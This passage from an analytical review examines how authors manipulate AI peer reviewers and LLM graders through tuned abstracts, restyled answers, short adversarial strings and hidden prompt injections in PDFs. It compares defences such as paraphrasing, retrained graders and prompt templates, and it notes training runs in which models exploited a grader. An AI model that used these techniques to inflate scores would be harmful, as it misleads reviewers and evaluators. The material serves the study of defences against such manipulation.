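Caps don't identify anyone who cheats, and detection from bids is unreliable. In Xing and Brian's simulation, no detector had an F1 score above 0.322 out of 1 when colluders hid their bids among honest ones, worked in a circle and manipulated text scores. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) instead proposes measuring how much a suspected group changes the results. It recommends keeping the most strongly suspected reviewers away from borderline papers linked to their group and putting a wider set of reviewers on a watchlist for later conferences. An honest reviewer could be on the watchlist,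 so organisers would need a way to check the suspicion before acting on it.

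## The trade-off between moving the system and staying plausible

A colluding reviewer usually reviews a paper alongside honest reviewers, who read the same edited abstract. People may also read a paper that its author has tuned for an AI reviewer. To avoid suspicion, an author therefore needs a rewrite that changes the software's output a lot but gives human readers little to object to.

In general terms, the author starts with a text x and looks for a rewrite x′ that solves this problem:

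maximise f(x′) − f(x), subject to d₁(x, x′) ≤ k₁, d₂(x, x′) ≤ k₂, and so on.

Here f is the output the author wants to raise, such as an AI reviewer's rating or a friendly reviewer's match score. Each d measures one kind of change to the text, and each k is the most of that change the author will accept. Tightening a limit can only rule out rewrites, so the best possible gain shrinks or stays the same. How fast it shrinks depends on the system and on what the limits measure.

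### Four ways to limit a rewrite

The simplest limit is a count of changed words. Eisenhofer and colleagues, who attacked a topic model used for reviewer matching, put two such limits in their version of the problem. If δᵢ is the change in how often word i appears, the limits apply to

the sum of |δᵢ| over all words, and the largest |δᵢ| for any one word.

The second limit stops the search from repeating one useful word dozens of times. With both limits off, selecting a reviewer typically changed the count of some word by 17, and rejecting one changed it by 43. Hidden text can hold that many changes, but a reader might well notice them in visible text. Word counts also don't measure changes in meaning, since deleting "not" changes only one word but can reverse a finding.

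Kaneko instead uses thresholds for BERTScore and perplexity to limit the loss of meaning and fluency. Kaneko chose the thresholds after trying three settings for each on a separate set of 64 papers, but doesn't report how much the ratings rose under each setting, so it's unknown how much a stricter filter would reduce the gain.

Li and colleagues require that a rewrite change the expert verdict V by no more than ε, a condition they call merit invariance. They reason that people will probably keep reviewing papers alongside AI, so a rewrite that lowered the human verdict could hurt the author more than it helped. That reason only rules out rewrites that experts like less, but the limit also applies to rewrites they like more, because an AI reviewer's higher rating is an error only if experts wouldn't also rate the new version higher.

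Merit invariance is the best of the four definitions but the hardest to apply. The Oxford team did not measure V or set a value for ε. They also set no perplexity limit, because they considered a capable language model's writing fluent enough.

A case in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* shows why measuring V matters. An AI reviewer criticised a paper for using only two datasets. The revised paper kept the same datasets, methods and results but presented the datasets as "complementary data regimes", and the reviewer then listed this as a strength. Three of the six original weaknesses disappeared from the review, the other three became milder, and the rating rose to 6 out of 10. The rewrite is merit-invariant only if experts would dismiss the new phrase as spin, but they might accept it as a fair reason for choosing those two datasets.

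Hsieh and colleagues edited abstracts to attract a colluding reviewer. With human readers in mind, they required each edited abstract to be consistent with the rest of the paper and coherent, meaning that it has an academic style, flows naturally and contains nothing scientifically false. They also capped the number of added sentences and keywords, and left titles alone because they suspected that changing them would attract more attention. These conditions still allow a change of emphasis, since a sentence about robot navigation can be true and fit the abstract even if the paper's authors have no interest in robots.

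### Meaning, grammar, overlap and suspicion

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) sorts limits on altered text into four kinds. A rewrite may have to keep the original's meaning, avoid new grammatical errors, overlap with the original's wording, or avoid making a reader suspect that someone altered it.

A rewrite can pass one of these tests and fail another. Deleting "not" leaves the grammar and nearly all the wording intact but changes the meaning. A misspelled word is an error but raises little suspicion. A sentence rewritten in biblical prose may keep its meaning but look bizarre in a machine-learning paper. Lin and colleagues used that style in one of their attacks on AI reviewers and describe such restyling as designed to be imperceptible to human readers, which is hard to believe.

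Overlap with the earlier draft matters least to an author, because reviewers don't normally see that draft. It helps mainly when someone compares the two versions, for example after a rejected paper is resubmitted.

Morris and colleagues also examined two programs that replace words with synonyms to make a classifier mislabel a text. The replacements often changed the meaning, and 38% introduced grammatical errors. When the team tightened the limits on replacements to match what human judges accepted, the attack success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. One of the two programs, TextFooler, is among those Lin and colleagues used on scientific papers.

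Those experiments used small classifiers that predate today's chatbots, so the drop could be very different for an LLM grader. Today's language models also make far fewer grammatical errors than a program that swaps single words, but their rewrites can still change the meaning. A success rate is weak evidence of how well plausible rewrites work unless somebody has checked that the rewrites are plausible.

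### How an exaggeration passes a similarity check

BERTScore matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities. Suppose a 200-word abstract contains the sentence "The method may reduce errors on some datasets", and the author changes it to "The method reliably eliminates errors on all datasets". Only three words differ. If the other 197 match perfectly and these three match at 0.5, the average is

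(197 × 1 + 3 × 0.5) / 200 = 0.9925.

This is far above Kaneko's threshold of 0.85, although the main claim is now much stronger and possibly false. At the same similarity per changed word, the author could replace up to 60 words before falling below the threshold. A perplexity limit wouldn't help, since the new sentence is as fluent as the old one. But a faithful paraphrase that replaced every word with one of similarity 0.8 would fail. BERTScore's word embeddings depend on context, so unchanged words would actually match slightly less than perfectly. Kaneko acknowledges that BERTScore may not fully capture whether two abstracts make equivalent claims.

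The checks on BITE, the program that restyles chatbot answers, have the same weakness. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 rate how well each kind of edit preserved meaning, from −1 to 1.

| Edit | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Redundant sentences | 1.000 |
| List of data fields | 1.000 |
| Headings, bold type and other formatting | 0.991 |
| Emoji | 0.986 |
| Loosely related fact | 0.950 |
| Claim that other people rate the answer highly | 0.940 |
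| Cheerful tone | 0.887 |
| Appeal to authority (an invented citation) | 0.717 |

The version with an invented claim about other people's ratings scored higher than the cheerful version, even though a cheerful tone need not add anything false. A threshold of 0.9 would accept the version with the false claim and reject the cheerful one.

Yang and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original answers and BITE's final answers. It averaged 0.916 on the AlpacaEval benchmark and 0.906 on Arena-Hard, which they take as evidence that the edits are faithful. Their baseline, which repeatedly rewrote answers for clarity under an instruction to add no facts, scored 0.905 and 0.797. BITE scored higher even though its answers may contain an invented book, so embedding similarity seems to reflect shared topic and wording more than the truth of the claims.

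Fluency checks have a different problem. Li and colleagues' finding that new abstracts were slightly less predictable than the originals depends on how they scored fluency. To get a score from 1 to 4, they divided the logarithm of the perplexity under GPT-2 XL by the logarithm of that model's vocabulary size. According to their description, a higher score means more fluent text:

fluency = 1 + 3 × (1 − log(perplexity) / log(vocabulary size)).

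The formula printed in the paper instead gives higher scores to less predictable text. This may be only an error in the write-up. But if the team used the printed formula and interpreted the scores as the paper describes, the rewritten abstracts were actually slightly more predictable.

The scale is also very coarse. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a 20% rise in perplexity lowers the score by 3 × log(1.2) / log(50,257), or about 0.05 points. A strategy could therefore reach Kaneko's 20% limit without noticeably changing the fluency score.

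### What human readers noticed

Kaneko asked three PhD students to compare 64 generated abstracts with the originals. They rated how closely the meaning matched from 0 (completely different) to 2 (exactly the same), and naturalness as academic writing on a similar scale. The abstracts came from ordinary paraphrasing, from Kaneko's search (PAA) and from PAIR, a jailbreak method that also improves its text over repeated attempts but doesn't limit how much the meaning can change. The table shows the students' average ratings.

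| Method | Meaning | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paraphrase | 1.67 | 1.63 |
| PAA | 1.73 | 1.70 |
| PAIR | 0.57 | 1.47 |

Abstracts rewritten with PAIR lost much of their original meaning but were not significantly less natural, so natural prose does not show that a rewrite has kept the original claims.

PAA's search for higher scores did no detectable damage to the meaning, but neither PAA nor ordinary paraphrasing preserved it perfectly. An average of 1.73 means that roughly 13% to 27% of PAA's ratings were below 2, the rating for abstracts that preserved every claim and detail. The students saw both versions, so they could judge changes in meaning, but the test doesn't show whether the new abstract would make a reviewer suspicious.

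Eisenhofer and colleagues did ask 21 security researchers whether they suspected manipulation. Fifteen were PhD students, and seven had never written a review. Each participant chose one of seven papers and, without knowing it, received either the original or a version edited to change which reviewers it would be assigned. The edits included added references, synonyms, misspellings, machine-written text and look-alike letters, but no hidden text boxes. Participants first wrote a short review and rated the paper's organisation, comprehensibility, bibliography, writing and formatting. They then learned that someone might have manipulated the paper and rated how likely this was from 1 to 5. They couldn't change their review at that point.

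The edited and original papers received similar ratings. Nobody gave a 5 for manipulation, and only one of the 12 edited papers got a 4. The participant who gave the 4 cited missing references and repetition, neither of which came from the attack. This participant had also noticed the spelling mistakes and machine-written text but hadn't taken them as signs of manipulation. Participants also suspected two of the nine original papers, so they detected 8% of the edited papers, and two of their three accusations were wrong.

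With only 12 edited papers, the true detection rate could be as high as 38%. No one compared the meaning of the two versions. The team infers that the meaning was preserved from the small number of edits and the similar ratings for organisation and comprehensibility.

Hsieh and colleagues ran a larger, preregistered trial with 58 participants, who all had or were working towards a PhD and had recently reviewed for AI conferences. Each skimmed two papers close to their expertise for about ten minutes and answered three yes-or-no questions. The researchers randomly gave each paper either an abstract edited to attract a particular reviewer or one that a language model had only paraphrased. Without the paraphrasing in the control, participants might have been reacting to machine-written prose rather than to the targeted edits. The trial produced 116 short reviews, 67 of edited abstracts and 49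 of controls.

| Question | "No", edited | "No", control | Adjusted p-value | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could you review this paper? | 22.7% | 18.8% | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| Is the abstract consistent with the paper? | 24.2% | 6.3% | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Is the abstract coherent? | 25.8% | 14.6% | 0.255 | 0.27 |

Readers noticed the loss of consistency. The difference in coherence was not significant, but with a power of 0.27, the trial had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a real difference of that size, so the result does not rule out a substantial loss of coherence. The written comments are some evidence of a loss, since complaints about writing style appeared in 25.4% of reviews of edited abstracts and 8.2% of the others.

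No participant identified malicious intent, but the questionnaire never asked about manipulation, which weakens this evidence. Participants in the smaller security study had to consider manipulation directly and still did badly.

Hsieh and colleagues argue that their trial probably exaggerates how noticeable the edits are. A program made the edits without human supervision and tried to add 12 keywords, compared with ten in the main experiments. It changed only the abstract, whereas a real author could also mention the new theme in the introduction. The questions also directed attention to the abstract. But a reviewer who spends hours on a paper might find inconsistencies that a ten-minute skim misses.

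### What plausibility costs

Eisenhofer and colleagues measured the trade-off most directly. They gave the attack a budget of visible edits for each paper. It allowed at most 25 added real references, five altered references, 25 synonyms, 20 misspellings and, in machine-written text, about ten words the attacker wanted. They then varied the budget from a quarter of this size to four times it. They used targets that needed no more than 1,000 word changes, and the attacker had full access to the topic model.

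| Edits allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Visible text only, basic budget | 40.75% |
| Visible text only, four times the budget | 67.13% |
| Visible text, look-alike letters and hidden text | 100% in almost all settings |

With visible text alone, quadrupling the budget raised the attack's success rate from about 41% to 67%. It also allowed up to 100 added references and 80 misspellings, which would make many papers look careless or strange. The evidence that readers miss the edits comes from a user study that tested only the basic budget, and nobody has shown that the edits stay plausible at the larger one.

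Allowing more edits occasionally made the attack less effective. The program spread its edits over eight passes, so a higher limit meant larger steps with more side effects, and the program sometimes got stuck. A higher limit can't make the best possible result worse, but it can cause an imperfect search to find a worse one.

Hsieh and colleagues found that success with embedding models also rose with the number of added keywords, in a test on 50 paper-reviewer pairs without a theme sentence. Adding the same number of keywords in several small batches worked better than adding them all at once, because each new search took the earlier edits into account. Writing more versions of a theme sentence and keeping the best one also helped, though with diminishing returns. An author with more computing time can therefore get a better match without making more visible changes.

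Human effort helps in a similar way. In the human-guided attacks, a person tried up to five ways of fitting in each keyword and left out words that were too technical, such as "Riemannian" in a paper on data privacy. When revising a theme sentence, the person could accept a loss of about 0.01 in similarity to make the text read better. These attacks still succeeded about as often as the automatic ones. The sample was small and the person could add more sentences, but the result suggests that making the text plausible mostly takes a careful author extra time. Hsieh and colleagues expect these abstracts to draw fewer complaints, though their trial didn't include any of them.

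No study has plotted how much AI reviewers' ratings rise against how strictly the rewriting is limited. Li and colleagues come closest, having tested three strategies. Writing a new abstract from a summary of the paper worked better than both the strictest strategy, meaning-preserving paraphrase, and the loosest, overclaiming. Drawing on the rest of the paper seems to help more than bolder framing.

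### Plausible deniability

An edit has plausible deniability if the author can give an innocent explanation that nobody can easily disprove. Unlike hidden text, visible edits have it. An awkward sentence, for example, may come from writing in a second language. An author may therefore prefer visible edits even though they work less often, as Eisenhofer and colleagues expect dishonest authors to do.

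Readers also complain about abstracts that nobody has manipulated, which helps authors who manipulate theirs. Hsieh and colleagues checked the original abstracts of the control papers and found that every type of complaint was justified for at least one of them. For instance, some participants objected that an abstract mentioned things missing from the paper, but the real authors had written it that way.

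A rough calculation shows how much this protects a manipulator. Suppose a conference receives 20,000 papers, 1% of them have manipulated abstracts, and one reviewer checks each abstract for consistency. At the rates in the trial, reviewers would complain about 24.2% of the 200 manipulated papers, or 48, and 6.3% of the 19,800 honest ones, or about 1,250. Fewer than 4% of the complaints would be about manipulated papers.

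Requiring complaints from two reviewers wouldn't help much. If the reviewers judged independently, about 12 manipulated and 79 honest papers would be flagged, so only 13% of the flagged papers would be manipulated, and 94% of all manipulated papers would go undetected. Real reviewers aren't independent, because a badly written honest abstract is likely to bother both of them. These figures are rough, since the 6.3% is based on about three abstracts, but a complaint about consistency is clearly far from proof of cheating.

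A colluding reviewer can deny the collusion just as easily, because honest reviewers also trim their archives. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that organisers should make such attacks harder to carry out rather than rely on detecting and punishing them afterwards.

An author may be able to hide the edits from the other reviewers. Authors usually type the abstract into a web form, and the matching software uses that version, while reviewers mostly read the PDF. Keywords that appear only in the form would therefore attract fewer complaints. Anyone could compare the two versions, but an author could explain small differences as last-minute editing.

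## Defences for language-model graders

Readers rarely notice anything wrong with a tuned text, and an odd abstract is weak evidence that its author tuned it. Most proposed defences therefore act on the text before grading, on the grader itself, or on the score afterwards, instead of trying to catch the author.

### Eight defences compared

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* provides the broadest comparison, using its RobustJudge framework to test eight defences for machine-translation graders against attacks meant to pass off poor translations as good. The table shows how many attacks still succeeded and how much of the grader's normal behaviour survived. For filters and detectors, normal behaviour means the share of honest texts they let through; for the other defences, it means how closely the scores of honest texts match their usual scores.

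| Defence | Attacks that still succeed | Normal behaviour kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 100% |
| Perplexity filter | 27.7% | 43.3% |
| Perplexity filter, passage by passage | 21.7% | 40.0% |
| Detection by another LLM | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Re-tokenisation | 16.8% | 29.7% |
| Markers around the submission | 61.1% | 93.4% |
| Instructions repeated after the submission | 63.8% | 92.2% |
| A warning about manipulation | 61.8% | 93.0% |
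| StruQ | 59.8% | 84.1% |

The figures for "None" follow from the reductions the study reports, but attacks on StruQ started from a higher rate of 66.3%. Re-tokenisation breaks words into unusual fragments, which disrupts a finely tuned attack string but also makes text that contains no attack harder for the grader to process. StruQ keeps the instructions and the submission in separate fields and strips the field markers from the submission.

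The study combines the two columns by averaging the attack success rate with the share of normal behaviour lost. Detection by another LLM has the lowest average of the eight defences, at 30.3%. But using no defence scores 29.9%, so by the study's own measure, none of the eight was worth using. The gap is tiny, and equal weights won't suit everyone. A conference can't turn away a third of its honest authors, but a developer training a chatbot can lose a third of the honest answers because it can generate more.

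*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for an attack that succeeded up to 73.8% of the time. A perplexity check, instruction filtering and content moderation each let many attacks through. With all the defences combined, the attack still succeeded about 42% of the time.

### Why fluent rewrites pass the filters

A perplexity filter can catch near-gibberish, but a paraphrased abstract is ordinary prose. Kaneko's search, PAA, already discards paraphrases that are much less predictable than the original, so an author who uses it has filtered the abstract before submitting it. The conference can't apply the same filter because it never sees the original.

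Short attack strings can be fluent too. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) used graders' own next-word predictions to find short answers that the graders would wrongly accept. These strings had perplexities of 1 to 100, compared with a million or more for strings from older methods. Removing every string that contained a formatting marker or certain words, such as verdicts, cut one grader's error rate from 30.4% to 1.4%, but another's fell only from 98.3% to 94.5% because ordinary words also fooled it.

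Detectors built for other purposes do no better. Yang and colleagues tested an OpenAI prompt-injection detector on several attacks. It caught every injection but none of the answers restyled by BITE, which contain no instructions to the grader. Lin and colleagues argue that detectors of AI-written text are also unsuitable, because they detect machine authorship rather than manipulation. Conferences often let authors and reviewers polish their language with an LLM, so such a detector would mostly flag people who followed the rules, many of them non-native English speakers.

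### Rewriting every submission

If a rewrite's effect on the score depends on its exact wording, paraphrasing it again should spoil that effect. Kaneko tested this on abstracts tuned with PAA, and a second paraphrase removed part of the score gain. A conference wouldn't know which passage an author had tuned, so Kaneko also tried paraphrasing between one and ten randomly chosen paragraphs from the rest of the paper. This removed less of the gain, but the reduction grew with the number of paragraphs paraphrased.

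Some of that drop may occur because the search picked text that scored well partly by chance. But that advantage would disappear at the first fresh review, so the steady decline with more paragraphs suggests a real effect. The effect might not be specific to manipulated papers, since Kaneko didn't report what the same treatment does to unmanipulated ones.

Paraphrasing also makes the AI reviewer judge words the author didn't write, and Kaneko's raters found that ordinary paraphrases don't always keep the full meaning. A conference that used this defence would need to show authors the version its AI reviewer read.

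Yang and colleagues tested a more thorough version on chatbot answers. A helper model rewrote every answer to remove stylistic elements before the grader scored it. The table shows how much higher BITE's answers scored than the originals.

| Benchmark and grading | BITE's lead | Lead after style removal |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, pointwise | 2.20 | 0.38 |
| AlpacaEval, pairwise | 1.10 | 0.03 |
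| Arena-Hard, pointwise | 2.41 | 0.06 |
| Arena-Hard, pairwise | 1.55 | 0.07 |

Rewriting the answers removed 83% to 98% of the lead, more than any other defence tried. Yang and colleagues object that honest answers also lost up to 0.64 points on the 9-point scale. But a general drop doesn't change which answer ranks first if every answer is rewritten the same way.

The spread of the scores is more worrying. After style removal, the standard deviation of the pointwise scores was 2.6 to 2.8 for honest answers but only 0.9 to 1.1 for BITE's answers. If style removal had restored each answer's original score, the two spreads would be similar. Although the averages match, weak answers may still be scoring too high and strong ones too low.

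A more direct defence for abstracts, which Kaneko didn't test, is to give the AI reviewer the paper without its abstract, or with a new abstract that a model writes from the body. The reviewer would then never see the tuned text. Authors would probably move on to the introduction and discussion, where the program in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* already worked. In its case study, the AI reviewer first wrote that a paper "addresses a genuine gap" and, after the edits, called the same contribution the first of its kind.

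### Prompts, panels and comparisons

It takes almost no extra work to put markers around a submission, repeat the instructions after it and warn the grader, but in RobustJudge's test, slightly more attacks succeeded with these defences than without them. The rest of the prompt matters much more. With Mistral 7B as a pairwise grader, one attack succeeded 37.5% of the time under one published prompt template and 96.3% under another.

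*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* therefore searched for a better template by changing one component at a time and keeping the version that best resisted an attack. With the resulting template, the grader writes its own answer before judging, which cut the attack success rate on Mistral from 96.3% to 14.2%. But the study's claim that this template consistently beats existing ones is wrong. On OpenChat 3.5, the model used in the search, attacks succeeded 6.1% of the time on average, compared with 2.1% under the search's starting template. Organisers need to test a prompt on the model they will use.

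Stricter instructions don't solve the problem either. Li, Wang and colleagues found that the review instructions mainly shifted all the scores up or down, while the size of a rewrite's effect depended on the reviewer model. A rewrite can therefore change a harsh reviewer's scores as much as a lenient one's.

Varying the grading prompt at random makes it harder for an attacker to learn from the grader. Yang and colleagues wrote three versions of the prompt and picked one at random for each score, which cut BITE's average gain by 43%, from 3.11 to 1.77. This also makes the scores of honest texts noisier, unless the grader averages over all three versions.

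A panel of different models is harder to fool than a single model. Suppose a conference averages the scores of three AI reviewers, and an author has tuned an abstract on one of them. If PAA's gains were 1.5 to 1.8 points on the targeted reviewer and 0.5 to 1.1 on the others, the average would rise by about 0.9 to 1.3. Taking the median would often discard the targeted reviewer's score and leave a gain closer to 0.5 to 1.1. Both methods reduce the attack's effect, but neither comes close to cancelling it. Asking one model several times helps even less, since it tends to repeat the same mistake.

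In RobustJudge, the most successful attack worked in 94.6% of pointwise tests and 51.1% of pairwise ones. These figures don't show that pairwise comparison is a strong defence, because the two kinds of test define success differently. In pointwise grading, an attack succeeds if the score rises by more than the improvement in content justifies, so ordinary variation between runs produces some successes. In pairwise grading, an attack succeeds if the grader picks a poor answer over a good reference answer. A grader choosing at random would do that half the time, so the grader under attack did no better than chance.

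Choosing a more capable grader didn't reliably help. Attacks raised GPT-5's scores 82.8% of the time, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o. GPT-5's increases were usually small, averaging about 1.2 points out of 10 after correcting for changes in content. The reasoning model gpt-oss-120B was more vulnerable than GPT-5, with scores rising 92.1% of the time and a corrected average increase of about 2.6 points.

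### Training graders on manipulated examples

Zhao and colleagues found that graders accept empty answers, and trained graders to reject them. They started with 160,000 graded answers that other researchers had used to train a grader. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution, kept only its first sentence, and labelled it wrong because such a sentence typically announces a plan without solving anything. They added these examples to the original 160,000, made sure that none of the added examples matched the ten empty answers in their test, and trained two models, which they called Master-RM.

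| Grader, all based on Qwen2.5-7B | Empty answers accepted, average | Worst case | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grader training | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Trained on the 160,000 answers | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM, with the 20,000 extra examples | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Agreement here is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. Most of the improvement came from ordinary training as a grader, and the extra examples mainly improved the worst case. Unlike the filters, the extra examples did not make the grader noticeably worse at grading.

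New attacks still fooled Master-RM on some questions. Li, Wu and Liu tested it with a large pool of strings they had found using other models. Depending on the subject, Master-RM accepted at least one of these strings for 2% to 10% of questions. In the same test, Zhao and colleagues' ten inputs almost never fooled it. The 2% to 10% range is a worst case because it assumes the attacker can pick whichever string works for each question.

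Li, Wu and Liu then retrained graders on the new strings, but the protection this gives can be narrow. Training Omni-Judge, a mathematics grader built on Llama 3, on 265 strings cut its acceptance of those strings from 99% to zero. Its acceptance of strings from other model families hardly changed (30.4% before and 32.3% after). Two kinds of string made up most of the training set. When the researchers gave all nine kinds equal weight, the acceptance rate for unfamiliar strings fell to 10%.

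Retraining a grader can also keep a model from learning to exploit it during training. In ten training runs, the original Qwen3-30B grader rewarded a small model for solving mathematics problems, and in ten others a retrained grader did. The original wrongly rewarded an average of 655 of the 8,000 answers in a run, and five runs collapsed into exploiting it. The retrained grader wrongly rewarded an average of 42, and none of its runs collapsed.

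All of these graders check an answer against a reference answer, which doesn't exist for a paper under review. To train an AI reviewer in the same way, developers would need pairs of papers that differ only in wording, and evidence from experts that both deserve the same rating. The studies of tuned abstracts haven't collected that evidence.

### Correcting scores and checking reviews

Style control adjusts scores after grading. It fits a regression that predicts a grader's scores from simple features such as length, headings and bold type, then subtracts the predicted contribution of style:

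adjusted score = s − (β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + βₙfₙ),

where s is the original score, each f is a feature and each β is its weight. In Yang and colleagues' pointwise tests, BITE's lead stayed at 2.19 points on AlpacaEval and fell from 2.41 to 2.19 on Arena-Hard. A more flexible, non-linear regression on 18 features did no better. The correction can remove only what its features measure, and a count of headings doesn't register a cheerful tone or a claim that other people rate the answer highly.

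Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1-mini read the grader's explanation of each score and flag those that focused on style. On AlpacaEval, it flagged 80.8% of explanations for honest answers and 79.5% of those for answers manipulated by BITE. On Arena-Hard, the rates were 6.4% and 2.8%, respectively. An organiser relying on these flags would have suspected honest answers slightly more often than manipulated ones.

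Kaneko looked for traces of tuning in the reviews and found that reviews of tuned papers had slightly higher perplexity when the score had risen more. The reviews' tone hardly changed with the score, so a high rating with a lukewarm review might be another warning sign. Li and colleagues at Oxford noticed that an AI reviewer's repeated ratings varied less after two of their three kinds of rewrite.

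None of these signals is a detector yet. Kaneko and the Oxford team compared each tuned paper with its original, but a conference has only the submitted version. The conference would have to judge whether a review's perplexity is high without the original for comparison, and reviews differ for many innocent reasons. Kaneko doesn't report how many tuned papers such a check would catch or how many honest ones it would flag.

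### Authors who know the defence

A defence that stops existing attacks may fail against an author who has read about it. The author no longer needs a rewrite x′ with a high score f(x′), but one that still scores well after the defence D has done its work:

maximise the average of f(D(x′)).

An author could easily plan for defensive paraphrasing. PAA already collects eight reviews of every candidate abstract, so the AI reviewer could read a different paraphrase each time without any extra reviews. The search would then select abstracts that keep their advantage after paraphrasing, such as those that frame the contribution more boldly. The defence works if the best abstract found this way gains little, which can't be shown by testing only abstracts tuned without the defence.

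RobustJudge acknowledges that it doesn't test attackers who know the defence, and leaves such attacks for later work. It did adapt its attack once, against Alibaba Cloud's PAI-Judge, which had largely withstood the standard attacks. A search guided by the service's scores didn't reliably raise them until irrelevant text was also added to the answer. The overall score of one flawed answer then ranged from about 4 to 8 out of 10, depending on the length of the added text. This is a single example, but the standard attacks alone would have made the service look robust.

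Li, Wu and Liu attacked their retrained graders again. A new search aimed at each grader found nothing that worked, but nearly 4,000 new strings found with two other models produced an error rate of 12.3% on Omni-Judge. The search therefore failed partly because it was weak, and a defender who relied on it alone would have been too optimistic about the graders' resistance to attack.

### False alarms when manipulation is rare

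Suppose a conference receives 10,000 papers, and 100 of them (1%) have been tuned for its AI reviewer. A detector that catches 80% of tuned papers and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones would be far better than any filter in RobustJudge's comparison. It would correctly flag 80 papers and wrongly flag 495 (5% of 9,900), so only 14% of the 575 flagged papers would be tuned.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common manipulation is. If 10% of authors tune their papers, the same detector flags 800 tuned papers and 450 honest ones, so 64% of its flags are correct. If only 1% do, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8% for half of the flags to be correct. Showing that a detector's rate is that low takes hundreds of papers known to be honest, because a detector that wrongly flagged none of 375 such papers could still have a true false-alarm rate of 0.8%.

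A flag can still be useful if it doesn't penalise the author. One extra human review for each of the 575 flagged papers would add about 2% to the workload of a conference that gives every paper three reviews. Honest authors would get a little more attention, and the tuned papers would get a reader who is less likely to be swayed by the wording. Rejecting the flagged papers instead would punish about six honest authors for every dishonest one.

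### Ratings, retries and human decisions

Organisers can also reduce what authors gain from a successful rewrite by leaving ratings out of AI reviews, as AAAI-26 did. Authors then have no AI rating to raise, although an overly favourable review can still mislead its readers.

Limiting repeated scoring pushes authors to test their rewrites on stand-in graders, so they keep only the part of the gain that transfers to the real grader. Returning comments without scores would also help, because BITE, PAA and the Oxford search all use scores to choose between versions. PAI-Judge gave its attackers detailed feedback by returning five sub-scores and an overall score for every answer.

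People make the final decision at most conferences, but they may not correct an AI's error. Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Review Lottery*, studied the effect of AI-assisted reviews at ICLR 2024, which received 7,404 submissions and 28,028 reviews. They ran a commercial detector, GPTZero, on the reviews and subtracted its flag rate on reviews written before ChatGPT. They estimate that reviewers wrote at least 15.8% of the reviews with AI help. The detector flagged at least one review for almost half of the submissions.

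Scores in AI-assisted reviews were on average 0.14 points higher than those in human reviews of the same paper, on a scale from 1 to 10. When another human reviewer had given the paper the lowest possible score, the difference was 0.45 points.

The team measured the effect on decisions by pairing papers on similar topics with the same number of reviews. In each pair, one paper had exactly one AI-assisted review and the other had none, and their scores were identical except for one review on each side. Papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. For borderline papers, whose other scores averaged between 5 and 6, the difference was 4.9 points, on top of an acceptance rate of 73.6%.

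These effects look too large for the scores alone to explain. A paper had about 3.8 reviews, so one review that is 0.14 points higher raises its average by less than 0.04. For that to raise the acceptance rate by 3.1 percentage points, each extra point of average score would have to raise the chance of acceptance by about 84 percentage points across all papers, including those certain to be rejected or accepted. The true effect may be smaller, since a p-value of 0.024 means the data are compatible with an effect of anywhere from about 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points. The paired papers may also have differed in ways that the matching missed, or the AI-assisted reviews may have been more persuasive.

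Russo Latona and colleagues' evidence still gives little reason to expect human decision-makers to discount an inflated review. If a rewrite raises one AI rating by half a point, that increase is more than three times the average difference they found. However, the Oxford search succeeded least often on papers the AI reviewer already rated borderline, where an extra point matters most. The direction of the bias may also have changed since 2024, because some newer models rate much more harshly than their predecessors.

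A conference can hold back its official AI review until the human reviewers have submitted their ratings, so that it can't influence them. But a reviewer who privately pastes a paper into a chatbot bypasses the filters, the panel and the limits on scoring, and may present the chatbot's rating as their own judgement.

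## Hidden instructions to AI reviewers, and what the rules forbid

Some authors try to control that private chatbot directly by hiding instructions to it in the paper, a form of prompt injection. Conferences now explicitly ban this, but their bans apply much more clearly to hidden commands than to carefully tuned abstracts.

### How invisible text reaches the model

Like reviewer-matching software, an AI reviewer may read the text stored in a PDF instead of the page as displayed. A person can't see white letters on a white page and will probably miss letters one point high, but software that reads the stored text extracts both. Scott Schlegel, a judge in Louisiana, warned of the same danger in courts, where an AI assistant summarising a legal brief reads the whole text layer, including anything the judge can't see (reprinted in Techdirt's *prompt injection* archive).

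The model may treat a hidden sentence as part of the reviewer's request because the paper and the request share one prompt. Having the model read the page as an image avoids this problem too.

A reworded abstract presents the same work more favourably without giving the AI reviewer a command, and the author usually needs many trial reviews to find a version that scores well. A hidden instruction takes a minute to write and may need no trials. But its purpose is harder to deny than that of a visible edit, and someone can sometimes find it just by searching the file for a likely word.

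Removing a hidden instruction after submission may not conceal it. In its 2026 call for papers, ICML announced that it would publish the originally submitted version of every accepted paper alongside the final one. Li and colleagues at Oxford write that organisers can prohibit hidden prompts, inspect files for them and punish the authors, whereas a rephrased abstract may look like ordinary editing.

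### From preprints to a retraction

The first widely reported cases date from July 2025. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Zhicheng Lin (2025) discusses 18 manuscripts on the preprint site arXiv that contained instructions to AI reviewers, some in white text. Lin distinguishes four types of instruction, from a simple demand for praise to a detailed evaluation framework. One author planned to withdraw the affected paper, but another defended the instruction as a legitimate test of whether reviewers were following the rules. News reports put the count at 17 preprints from 14 institutions, according to *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (Tomorrow's Publisher, 2026).

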